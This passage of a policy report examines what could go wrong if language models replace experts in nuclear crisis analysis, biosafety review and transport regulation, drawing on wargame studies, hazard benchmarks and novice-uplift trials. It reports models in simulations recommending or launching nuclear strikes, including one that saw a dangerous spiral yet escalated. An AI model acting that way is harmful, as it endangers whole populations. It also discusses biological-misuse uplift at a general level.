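| Gemini | 79% (3 Flash) | 1.9% (3.1 Pro Preview) |
| GPT | 64% (5.2) | Under 1.9% (5.2) |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. In an average game in Payne's study, two players made roughly 31 choices over about 16 turns. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. Low rates for single answers are therefore less reassuring than they look, because a real crisis involves many decisions. But this accounts for only about half of Payne's 95%. The rest presumably reflects the rules and how each side's moves provoked the other.

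### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Neither study involved a human leader. Payne notes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A president who read a model's advice would also hear from generals and diplomats, and would fear nuclear war in a way a model may not. The simulations show which options a model might favour but not whether anyone would follow its advice. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together. One useful experiment would compare officials' decisions in the same crisis with and without a model's advice.

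Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so it is unclear whether the models are more aggressive than people. They cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China conflict, but that game had no nuclear options. All the models in these studies are weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

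Language models can change their advice on nuclear weapons when asked the same question again. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not others. Two offices could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and receive opposite advice. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended it, then show colleagues only that answer.

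The advice also depended on which country was asking. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. The difference could still affect threat analysis. An analyst who asked a model what North Korea was likely to do next would want to know whether the answer came from current evidence or from the country's reputation.

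Forecasting an opponent's move is close to an intelligence analyst's work, so the forecasts in Payne's games may reveal more about how models would analyse threats than their choices do. The forecasts were often accurate, but some failed when it mattered most. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces because its earlier nuclear threats had been empty, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they dismissed Egyptian preparations for war partly because earlier alarms had not been followed by war. A model could leave a country unprepared by underestimating a threat, or start a war by exaggerating one.

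### What states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

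These promises would prevent some of the worst designs, such as a system that launched missiles by itself when it detected an attack. But they are not binding, and they mainly concern the final decision, which a leader with full control could still base on a false report. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in command and intelligence systems could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

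The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 went further, promising that a human would stay "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. Yet humans were in the loop throughout the affair of the Chinese ship. An analyst asked the chatbot and circulated the report, and officers planned the boarding. Closing this gap would require a promise about the evidence itself, such as that at least one source behind any nuclear warning will reach human analysts without passing through a model.

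### Could models calm a crisis?

The best argument for using models in intelligence work is that people already miss things, sometimes with terrible results. In February 2026, a US missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its computer systems did not share information. A model that searched every database for objections to a target might have found the note in seconds. But the US military was also using AI to select targets on a large scale in that war, and when targets come faster, people have less time to check each one.

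A model could also look for weaknesses in a report that an enemy is preparing to attack. It could trace which reports come from the same source, so that leaders don't count the same evidence twice. It could compare an official statement about a ship with the ship's recorded position, or suggest harmless explanations for trucks at a missile base. If it did in two minutes what takes analysts ten, a leader with half an hour's warning would have eight more minutes to think.

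Leaders would gain that time only if they used it to check the evidence rather than to act sooner. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that AI's military advantages create risks when speed takes precedence over verification. One of CNN's sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

No study has yet measured whether models calm real crises, and the evidence from simulations is mixed. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified that each side might be misreading the other's defensive preparations as an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but still launched a large nuclear campaign.

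The risk depends largely on which part of the work the model does. If analysts write the report and the model searches for evidence against it, missed evidence leaves them roughly where they would have been without the model, provided that they don't treat an empty search as proof that the report is right. If the model produces the finding, as it did with the Chinese ship, any errors it makes are new, and someone else has to catch them before the aircraft take off.

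## What could follow if models replace experts in biology laboratories and biosecurity?

Biosafety means preventing accidents with dangerous microbes, while biosecurity means preventing their theft and deliberate misuse. Language models could cause harm in either area. A model in an expert's post, such as reviewing the hazards of an experiment, could cause an accident by giving wrong advice to people who mean well. Someone who wants to do harm could also get expertise from a model that would once have required a trained accomplice.

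Most research on AI and biology concerns misuse. Accidents are more closely connected to replacement, because they can happen without bad intentions once a university or company gives a model an expert's job.

### A project rated too safe

Before a laboratory starts work on a microbe, a biosafety reviewer rates how dangerous the project is. The rating determines the staff's workspace, protective equipment and medical checks. If it is too low, the staff can follow all the rules and still be in danger.

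In this invented scenario, a university has used a language model to rate the risk of projects for two years, and a biosafety officer signs each rating. A research group proposes to modify a microbe that laboratories have handled safely for decades. The model finds hundreds of similar projects rated low-risk and gives this one the same rating. The applicants mention on page nine of their application that the change might help the microbe spread between people. The officer reads only the model's summary, which leaves this out.

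Months after work begins in an ordinary laboratory, a technician becomes infected, mistakes the illness for a cold and goes home by train. The size of the outbreak depends mostly on how many people each infected person goes on to infect. If the average is 0.5, the outbreak soon ends, after about two cases in total. If the average is two, the number of new cases tends to double with each round of infection until immunity or public health measures slow the spread.

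Most laboratory infections do not spread beyond the infected worker. In this scenario, ventilated cabinets might have prevented the infection, and a nurse who knew about the project might have tested the technician on the first day of illness. A pandemic would occur only if those safeguards failed, the microbe spread easily, and health authorities detected it too late to trace contacts.

People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS after their laboratory used material containing the virus outside high containment, believing the virus was inactive. Nine people fell ill and one died before health authorities stopped the outbreak. A model could repeat such a misjudgement at many institutions. If 40 universities used the same model, it could give similar projects the same low risk rating at all of them, whereas 40 human reviewers would probably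 disagree with one another, and some would ask questions.

### A robot that repeats a mistake

In an automated laboratory, an AI agent plans experiments and robotic equipment carries them out. The laboratory can run far more experiments than a person at a bench, possibly without anyone looking closely at any of them.

Suppose a company uses such a laboratory to check a new hospital test for an infectious disease. On the first day, the agent misreads a label and chooses the wrong reference sample. It then compares 2,000 experiments with that sample. The wrong sample pushes every result in the same direction, so the results agree with one another. Scientists usually find repetition reassuring because it tends to cancel out random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that every experiment shares. The company sells a test that misses a third of infections, and hospitals send infectious patients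 home.

A second laboratory with its own samples could find the error within days. The scenario becomes serious only if an outbreak begins after the company has skipped that check or the second laboratory has reused the agent's data.

The United States had a milder version of this problem in February 2020, when the government's first Covid-19 test kits were faulty and the country lost weeks of testing. Local laboratories noticed quickly because the kits reacted to samples that contained no virus. False negatives would have been harder to notice, since most people they tested at the time were uninfected.

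### An outbreak missed or invented

Outbreak analysts search hospital reports, laboratory results and news for signs of a new disease. Language models suit this work because they can read thousands of documents a day in many languages, but they could miss an outbreak or report one that does not exist.

Google Flu Trends, an earlier automated statistical tool that estimated influenza from internet searches, missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was about twice the official figure. Public health agencies could see that the tool was wrong because they had their own reports from doctors. An agency that had replaced those reports with the tool would have had nothing to compare it with.

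A missed signal delays the response. If cases double every five days, a 20-day delay means 16 times as many cases when the response begins. False alarms also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. Officials who have been through a false alarm may also hesitate to act when an outbreak is real.

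A language model can also mislead an analyst about how good the evidence is. In an outbreak, it matters whether an estimate of the death rate comes from observed patients or from a mathematical model. *EpiLens* (2026) describes a tool that collects and labels research papers on epidemics. When its developers compared its labels with hand-made ones for 214 papers, the tool had recognised only 65% of the papers based on modelling. It labelled 70% of all the papers as empirical, compared with 59% in the hand labels. An analyst who trusted the tool's labels would overestimate how much of the evidence came from direct observation. The test measured how well the tool sorted papers, so it is only weak evidence about how well a model would detect an outbreak.

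### Expert-level troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well someone can solve practical problems in virology experiments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published it in 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review and testing. About two-thirds include an image.

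Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), even an open model built for programming roughly matched the experts on the questions without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a high score shows knowledge that could matter for misuse, but not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

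Virologists can judge most statements correctly and still score low on this test. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a participant must identify all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a question has five statements and the errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get only 22% of questions right, and someone who judges about 88% correctly will get 52% right. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and, unlike at work, could not ask a colleague.

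GPT-5.5 therefore knows more than the typical specialist under these conditions, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one mistake. In a laboratory, how much a mistake matters depends on which statement is wrong. A wrong explanation for slow cell growth might waste a week, but staff could be in danger if they rely on a wrong answer that a sample is no longer infectious.

### Poor hazard recognition

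Models do much worse at noticing danger. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a robot's cameras to photograph a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure for hazardous work). They built 164 tasks from these scenes. Some were harmless, and some were so dangerous that the model should refuse. For each task, a model had to list the hazards, explain what could go wrong and plan the robot's actions.

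Trained people scored 87.3 out of 100 on this open-ended part, while GPT-5.2, the best model in the main results, scored 53.7. In tasks with moderate or high risk, people underrated the danger 5.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 32.9% of the time. A biosafety reviewer with GPT-5.2's error rate would underrate the danger of about a third of moderate- and high-risk projects.

GPT-5.2 also raised many false alarms. It found 61% of the hazards that human annotators had marked, but only 26% of the hazards it listed matched theirs. For trained people, both figures were close to 90%. A reviewer given such a list would have to search for the real dangers among many doubtful ones, and might stop reading the warnings.

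Multiple-choice questions made the models look safer than they were. GPT-5.2 scored 76% on the multiple-choice questions and people scored 92%, a much smaller gap than on the open-ended tasks. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 73.2% on multiple choice, but Claude scored almost ten points higher when the models had to find the hazards themselves. A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice score would have missed this difference.

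LABSHIELD covers laboratories in general, so it does not show how well models judge biological hazards. The models had to work from images, whereas a biosafety reviewer mostly reads text. Another language model graded some of the answers. Stronger models have also come out since the test. An older test, LabSafety Bench, has more than 3,000 items on laboratory hazards, but Sun and colleagues point out that it does not test agents that act in a laboratory or check whether they refuse unsafe instructions.

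### How one model can be good at one and bad at the other

ProtocolQA, another common biology test, uses troubleshooting questions. Its developers took published laboratory instructions, changed or removed a step, and asked which step needed correcting. Each question therefore reveals that there is an error to find, whereas a hazard reviewer has to notice an unmentioned danger in a proposal whose authors think it is safe.

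A person who asks a model for help with an experiment has usually already selected the relevant facts, but in a real laboratory the model must find them itself. On LABSHIELD's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 got 92% right when it had to reason about a scene but only 69% when it had to perceive what was there. Sun and colleagues found that models gave little attention to transparent glassware, which often holds the dangerous liquid.

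Troubleshooting an experiment and reviewing its biosafety can have opposite aims, because the troubleshooter tries to make the experiment work while the reviewer has to consider whether it should go ahead at all. A model trained to be helpful may treat the reviewer's question as a problem to get around. This is plausible but untested. Human experts can have the same weakness, which is one reason institutions do not let researchers approve their own projects.

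When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the models' instructions, the models' safety performance fell substantially. A laboratory could therefore improve a model's judgement by giving it the local rules, though no set of rules covers every new experiment.

### Expertise without an accomplice

Someone who wants to cause harm with biology but lacks the training has traditionally needed help from an expert. This is a barrier because few people have the skills, most would refuse, and any of them might go to the police. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. A model that gave expert help on demand could weaken this barrier. It could also refuse, but that depends on safeguards its developer must build and maintain.

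Laboratory staff notice when a colleague orders something odd or works alone at strange hours. If agents did most of the work, fewer people would be there to notice, which could also weaken the barrier, even if the agents refused every harmful request they recognised.

Someone with expert advice would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Whether a model would have changed that depends on how much of the cult's difficulty was a lack of advice. Two studies from February 2026 give some evidence on how much a model's advice helps, though they seem at first to disagree.

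### Two studies of novices

Zhang and colleagues studied biology tasks that people can do on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training mostly did one long programming task each. Some participants used several language models and the internet, while others used only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

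Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times what it was. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

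In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with language models. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks, three of which formed the core set. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

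Only nine people completed the core set. Four of them had used models and five had not.

| | Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Success with internet only | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core set |
| Success with models as well | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the core set |
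| Main weakness | Only ten people answered the written questions | Too few people finished to reveal a moderate effect |

The tasks explain more of the difference than the models do, since both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A participant can copy a model's correct answer on a computer task, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the advice by hand and recognise whether it is working. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show a skilled person's hand movements.

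Novices were also poor at judging the models' answers. In the laboratory, models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and participants without a biology background were unlikely to spot them. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more did not succeed more often. In the computer study, the models alone usually did better than novices who used them.

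The laboratory result is also uncertain because few participants in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to do so. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the internet group's rate or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

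The trial's other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues ran many comparisons, and one could reach significance by chance. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

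Models may help novices mainly by finding the right information, and help less once novices have it. On a long virology task in the computer study, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the most important research paper. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, which is no clear difference. The evidence is imperfect, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

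Both studies also give reason to worry about accidents. In the computer study, participants who used models scored only about 45% when they said they were 100% sure. They were better calibrated than the internet group, who scored about 35% when equally sure, but an inexperienced worker who is wrong more than half the time when certain is dangerous in any laboratory.

### Thin evidence or a reason for caution?

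Peppin and colleagues argue that popular fears about AI and biology go beyond the evidence. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack. One study, with student participants, reported a danger but had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by the research institute RAND (45 participants) and by OpenAI (100 participants) had such a group and found no significant benefit from the models. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to show whether it was significant.

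Peppin and colleagues also object that such studies cover only the start of a long process. An attacker with a plan must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. They recommend studying the whole process, with biologists and risk specialists involved, before basing policy on tests of what models know.

*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that skill in handling living organisms is a greater barrier to biological attacks than getting hold of materials. Organisms are unpredictable, so people learn this skill through long trial and error. The article also draws on history, in which biological attacks have been rare and those by non-state groups have been basic.

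Part of this case is out of date, because newer results show that models can add something to a web search. The studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed used GPT-4-era models, and Zhang and colleagues have since found a large benefit on computer tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attack. Those with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans, with fewer critical failures, than those with only the internet.

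The objection about the rest of the chain has held up better. Hong and colleagues' trial, the best public evidence on the laboratory stage, found no significant benefit on the core tasks. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. But the trial tested novices with mid-2025 models. People with some training might gain more, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

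The history can also be read in more than one way. If practical skill is the main barrier because people acquire it slowly through trial and error, a model that is good at troubleshooting might shorten that process. An eight-person laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 found no benefit from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well at basic tasks, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill might be a smaller barrier than many people think. In Hong and colleagues' much larger trial, however, more than nine in ten participants failed to finish the core set of tasks, which suggests that hands-on skill is still a substantial barrier for harder tasks.

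Anthropic argues for caution even though it considers an attack unlikely, because the impact could be high if a virus spread far beyond its first victims.

The two sides disagree mostly about how likely an attack is without models, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 per year, and models raise that chance by 40%. They would then add an average of 40 deaths a year. If the starting chance were 1 in 10 million, the same 40% increase would add an average of one death every 25 years. The possible harm is the same size in both cases, so deciding how much caution is justified also requires an estimate of the starting chance. As Peppin and colleagues say, there is little evidence on which to base one.

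Limited evidence is not a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Attacks have been rare partly because few people had both the skill and the wish to carry one out, so their past rarity is a poor guide to future risk if more people are gaining the skill. Temporary precautions are reasonable while better trials are under way, particularly if they place little burden on legitimate researchers. They are harder to justify if they block ordinary work on vaccines and diagnostic tests, which also saves lives.

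The argument from self-spreading harm applies equally to accidents. A microbe that escapes because a reviewer underestimated its danger spreads in the same way as one released on purpose. But developers' safeguards against misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests, would do little to prevent the accident, because the biosafety office is asking a legitimate question and the model is answering it wrongly.

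## What could follow if models write transport rules or direct traffic?

A transport safety rule applies to every airline, pipeline or railway in the country, so a mistake in one can spread much further than a mistake in a single laboratory. The officials who write these rules are analysts, and in the United States their department wants a language model to do most of the drafting. Air traffic controllers are operators, and language models have made far less progress in that work.

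### The plan to draft rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules include those for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing that sets out a new rule. An employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

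Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can take months or years. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough."

Several employees were alarmed. They said that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject and of existing law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible", and another thought the presenter wanted to turn the staff into proofreaders. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

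Some outside experts thought that a closely supervised model could save time as a research assistant, but that giving it too much responsibility could lead to deficient rules and break the legal requirement for reasoned decisions. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, with a lot of scepticism. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America was more worried because so many specialists had left the government. The department had lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, or about 7%, including more than 100 lawyers. The figure does not show how many worked on safety rules.

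The plan may also have been partly for show. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rulemaking, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it marketing.

### What has happened since

According to ProPublica's sources, the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not yet published it. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have identified any published rule as written by Gemini. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists six proposals from July to September 2026, on subjects such as airline medical kits. It gives their titles and comment deadlines but not how officials drafted them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model was involved.

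The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy of 26 August (2026) requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used in a final action document, but does not specify how thorough the review must be. The policy also requires the department to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, though staff must first copy any official records into another system. If nobody saved the exchange, accident investigators ten years later might never learn whether the model or a person had left something out of a rule.

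Courts provide another check. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports former officials' warning that judges may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that such decisions will be harder to explain and defend. But a court hears a case only if someone sues, and judges mostly examine whether an agency followed the law and gave reasons, so they are unlikely to notice a missing instruction about brakes.

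Officials could also use models to remove rules. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. In its *administrative rulemaking guidance and enforcement procedures* (2026), the Department of Transportation told a restored task force to recommend which rules to repeal, replace or change. That rule does not assign the work to a model, but officials might well use one to shorten old rules.

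### A missing condition

In this invented scenario, officials ask a model to shorten the rules for parking freight trains. The old rule requires the crew to set the hand brakes and then check, with the air brakes released, that the hand brakes alone hold the train. The model's version requires the crew to set the hand brakes and check that the train does not move. It is half as long and easier to read, but it omits the requirement to release the air brakes for the check.

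The old rule included the condition because air brakes can leak. If they are on during the check, the train will stay still even if the hand brakes are too weak to hold it. This reason appeared in the rule's preamble, where an agency explains its thinking. One employee recalled that the presenter at the Gemini demonstration dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad".

The reviewing official has never worked on a railway and sees nothing wrong with the new sentence. One retired engineer objects during the public comment period, but software files the objection with 900 others under "braking, general". Railways rewrite their manuals and retrain their crews. For six years, the shortened check seems to work, because the air brakes usually hold until the next crew arrives. Then a locomotive shuts down overnight on a hill above a town, the air leaks out of the brakes, and a train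 carrying chlorine rolls away.

A physically similar accident happened in July 2013, when an oil train rolled into Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and killed 47 people. Its engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, which made it look as if the hand brakes could hold the train. The engineer had broken a good rule, which required the hand brakes to hold the train alone, whereas in the invented case the rule itself is bad and every crew in the country follows it.

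The railway in the scenario could still prevent the disaster by parking such trains on level ground or fitting a device that derails a runaway before it reaches the town. A strong tank might also survive the crash, and a railway might keep the old check voluntarily. But the omission is a latent error, and each year without an accident makes the shorter rule look safer.

Elizabeth Skerry of the advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, she argues that properly checking AI output would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves. Guerra and Khlaaf argue much the same about reactor licensing. Skerry's claim is untested, and it seems too strong for a revised rule, because an official could list every condition in the old text and mark which ones survive in the new one. A model could help make the list. An entirely new rule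 has no old text to compare, so the reviewer has to know what it should contain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when expert review weakens. Boeing gave the aircraft software that pushed its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was close to stalling. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far each activation could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA reviewers did not learn of the change. The FAA had also let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

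As with the brake rule, the reviewers worked from documents that left out something important, and they had too little independent knowledge to notice. But the FAA was certifying one aircraft, not writing a rule for a whole industry, and the software had nothing to do with language models. People at Boeing also knew about the change, and the company admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. When a model drops a condition by accident, there may be nobody who knows and could speak up. The case is good evidence that weak review can let a deadly flaw through, but not that using Gemini would weaken review.

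### Which traffic systems use language models?

No air traffic authority appears to let a language model give instructions to aircraft. The largest US project is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the U.S. Department of Transportation unveiled in September 2026. The department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* describes an "AI-supported engine" that combines 200 streams of data, such as weather and flight paths, so that specialists can foresee congestion and recommend changes. The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing to build the FAA's predictive* (2026) reported that the FAA wanted the system to predict conflicts two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes.

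None of this requires a language model, and the announcement does not mention one. Two companies that worked on the project told Politico that it would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions (*AI in the sky*, 2026). In Britain, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have gone further by letting an AI agent direct simulated traffic over London, according to the magazine Aerospace America. That agent also seems to be a specialised system, not a language model.

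The projects that do use language models are smaller. Berro, Stefani and Christensen (2026), in *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)*, present a German prototype that runs only in simulation. A controller describes in ordinary words how to resolve a conflict between two flights, a conventional tool works out the possible solutions, and the language model helps pick the one closest to the controller's words. De Vries (2025), in *Structured Command Extraction from ATC Communications Using Open and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether language models could turn radio conversations into structured data. *GenAI models for ATM* describes a model that tags notices to pilots by subject.

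Rail dispatch and shipping have no comparable public plans. Railways use plenty of automation, such as US systems that brake a train before it passes a stop signal, but these systems follow fixed rules. In 2024, Waymo described a research model, built on Gemini, that turned camera images into driving plans. Most policy covers automated driving in general. For example, Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars.

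### How 99% accuracy can hide a fatal error

In February 1989 a controller near Kuala Lumpur told a cargo jet to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The captain heard "two" as "to" and replied "OK, four zero zero". Nobody corrected him, and the aircraft hit a hill at a little over 400 feet, killing all four people on board.

A system that transcribes ten instructions of ten words each and gets one word wrong has a word accuracy of 99%. But if that error turns "two four zero" into "two five zero", the system records 25,000 feet, where another aircraft may be flying, instead of 24,000, and one of the ten instructions could cause a collision. If errors occurred at random at this rate, about 10% of ten-word instructions would contain at least one. Most of these errors would be harmless, such as a missing "good morning", but an ordinary accuracy score counts them the same as a wrong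 altitude.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models could extract instructions and details from 500 radio messages between controllers and pilots in the United States and Europe. Five controllers marked the correct answers for each message. Another 40 controllers, from China, Singapore and India, rated how serious it would be to get each kind of detail wrong. On the resulting scale, an aircraft's callsign, an altitude and a runway each have a weight of 1, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5, and the name of the next controller to contact has 0.2.

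The main score for one instruction multiplies its details together:

score = m₁^(w₁/W) × m₂^(w₂/W) × …

Here w is the weight of a detail, W is the sum of the weights, and m is about 1 if the model got the detail right and 0.00001 if it did not. An instruction with a callsign (weight 1), an altitude (weight 1) and a condition (weight 0.5) has a W of 2.5. If only the altitude is wrong, a weighted average gives 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, which looks like a partial success, but the multiplied score is 0.00001^(1/2.5), or 0.01. If the model misses only the condition, the weighted average is 0.8 and the multiplied score is 0.1.

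GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models without extra help, scored 0.737 on an ordinary measure and 0.541 on the consequence-weighted one. The other seven also scored lower on the second measure, with the weakest falling from 0.308 to 0.109. GPT-5.4's score fell because the consequence-weighted measure uses multiplication, so several right details can't make up for a wrong one. The weights alone don't explain the drop, since its weighted average was 0.774, higher than its ordinary score.

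When controllers judged 200 of the models' outputs, their ratings matched the multiplied score better than the ordinary one (correlations of 0.68 and 0.44), which suggests that the lower scores are not just the result of a harsher formula. The results are also worrying on a simpler measure, with GPT-5.4 getting every instruction and every required detail right in only 44% of messages. Some of the failures were less serious than they sound, because the model kept the right heading but put it in the wrong field.

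Even the stricter score can look good when averaged. In the example with one wrong altitude, nine instructions would score 1 and the tenth 0.01, for an average of 0.90. An aviation authority would need to see the number of critical errors as well as the average.

For a second test, Chang and colleagues used 1,000 "readbacks", in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can check it, and planted errors in 700 of them. GPT-4o mini rated 459 of the readbacks as less dangerous than they were, compared with 49 for Qwen-Plus. The two models had almost the same consequence-weighted score on the first test, so an authority that had run only that test would have thought them about equally safe.

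Extra training helped a great deal. Small models that Chang and colleagues trained to prioritise critical details scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on the first test, better than GPT-5.4 without such training. Stronger general models have come out since. The test used a selected set of messages and artificial readback errors, so it does not measure how often a model would fail in a control centre. Chang and colleagues say that none of the models is ready for use there without further validation.

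### From a lost condition to a collision

The models often left out conditions, so this invented scenario begins with a missing one. A control centre uses a language model to turn controllers' speech into text messages for the cockpit. A controller tells flight A to climb to 35,000 feet after passing RIVER, a point on its route, because flight B will cross its path at 34,000 feet before flight A reaches that point. The model sends "climb to 35,000 feet". The pilots confirm the message as they received it, the system shows the controller a green tick, and flight A starts to climb at once.

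Radar software should warn the controller that the two aircraft are converging. If it doesn't, or if the controller reacts too late, the collision avoidance equipment on board will tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. This equipment takes its data directly from the other aircraft, so the model's mistake does not affect it. A collision at this height is very unlikely, because all of these defences would have to fail.

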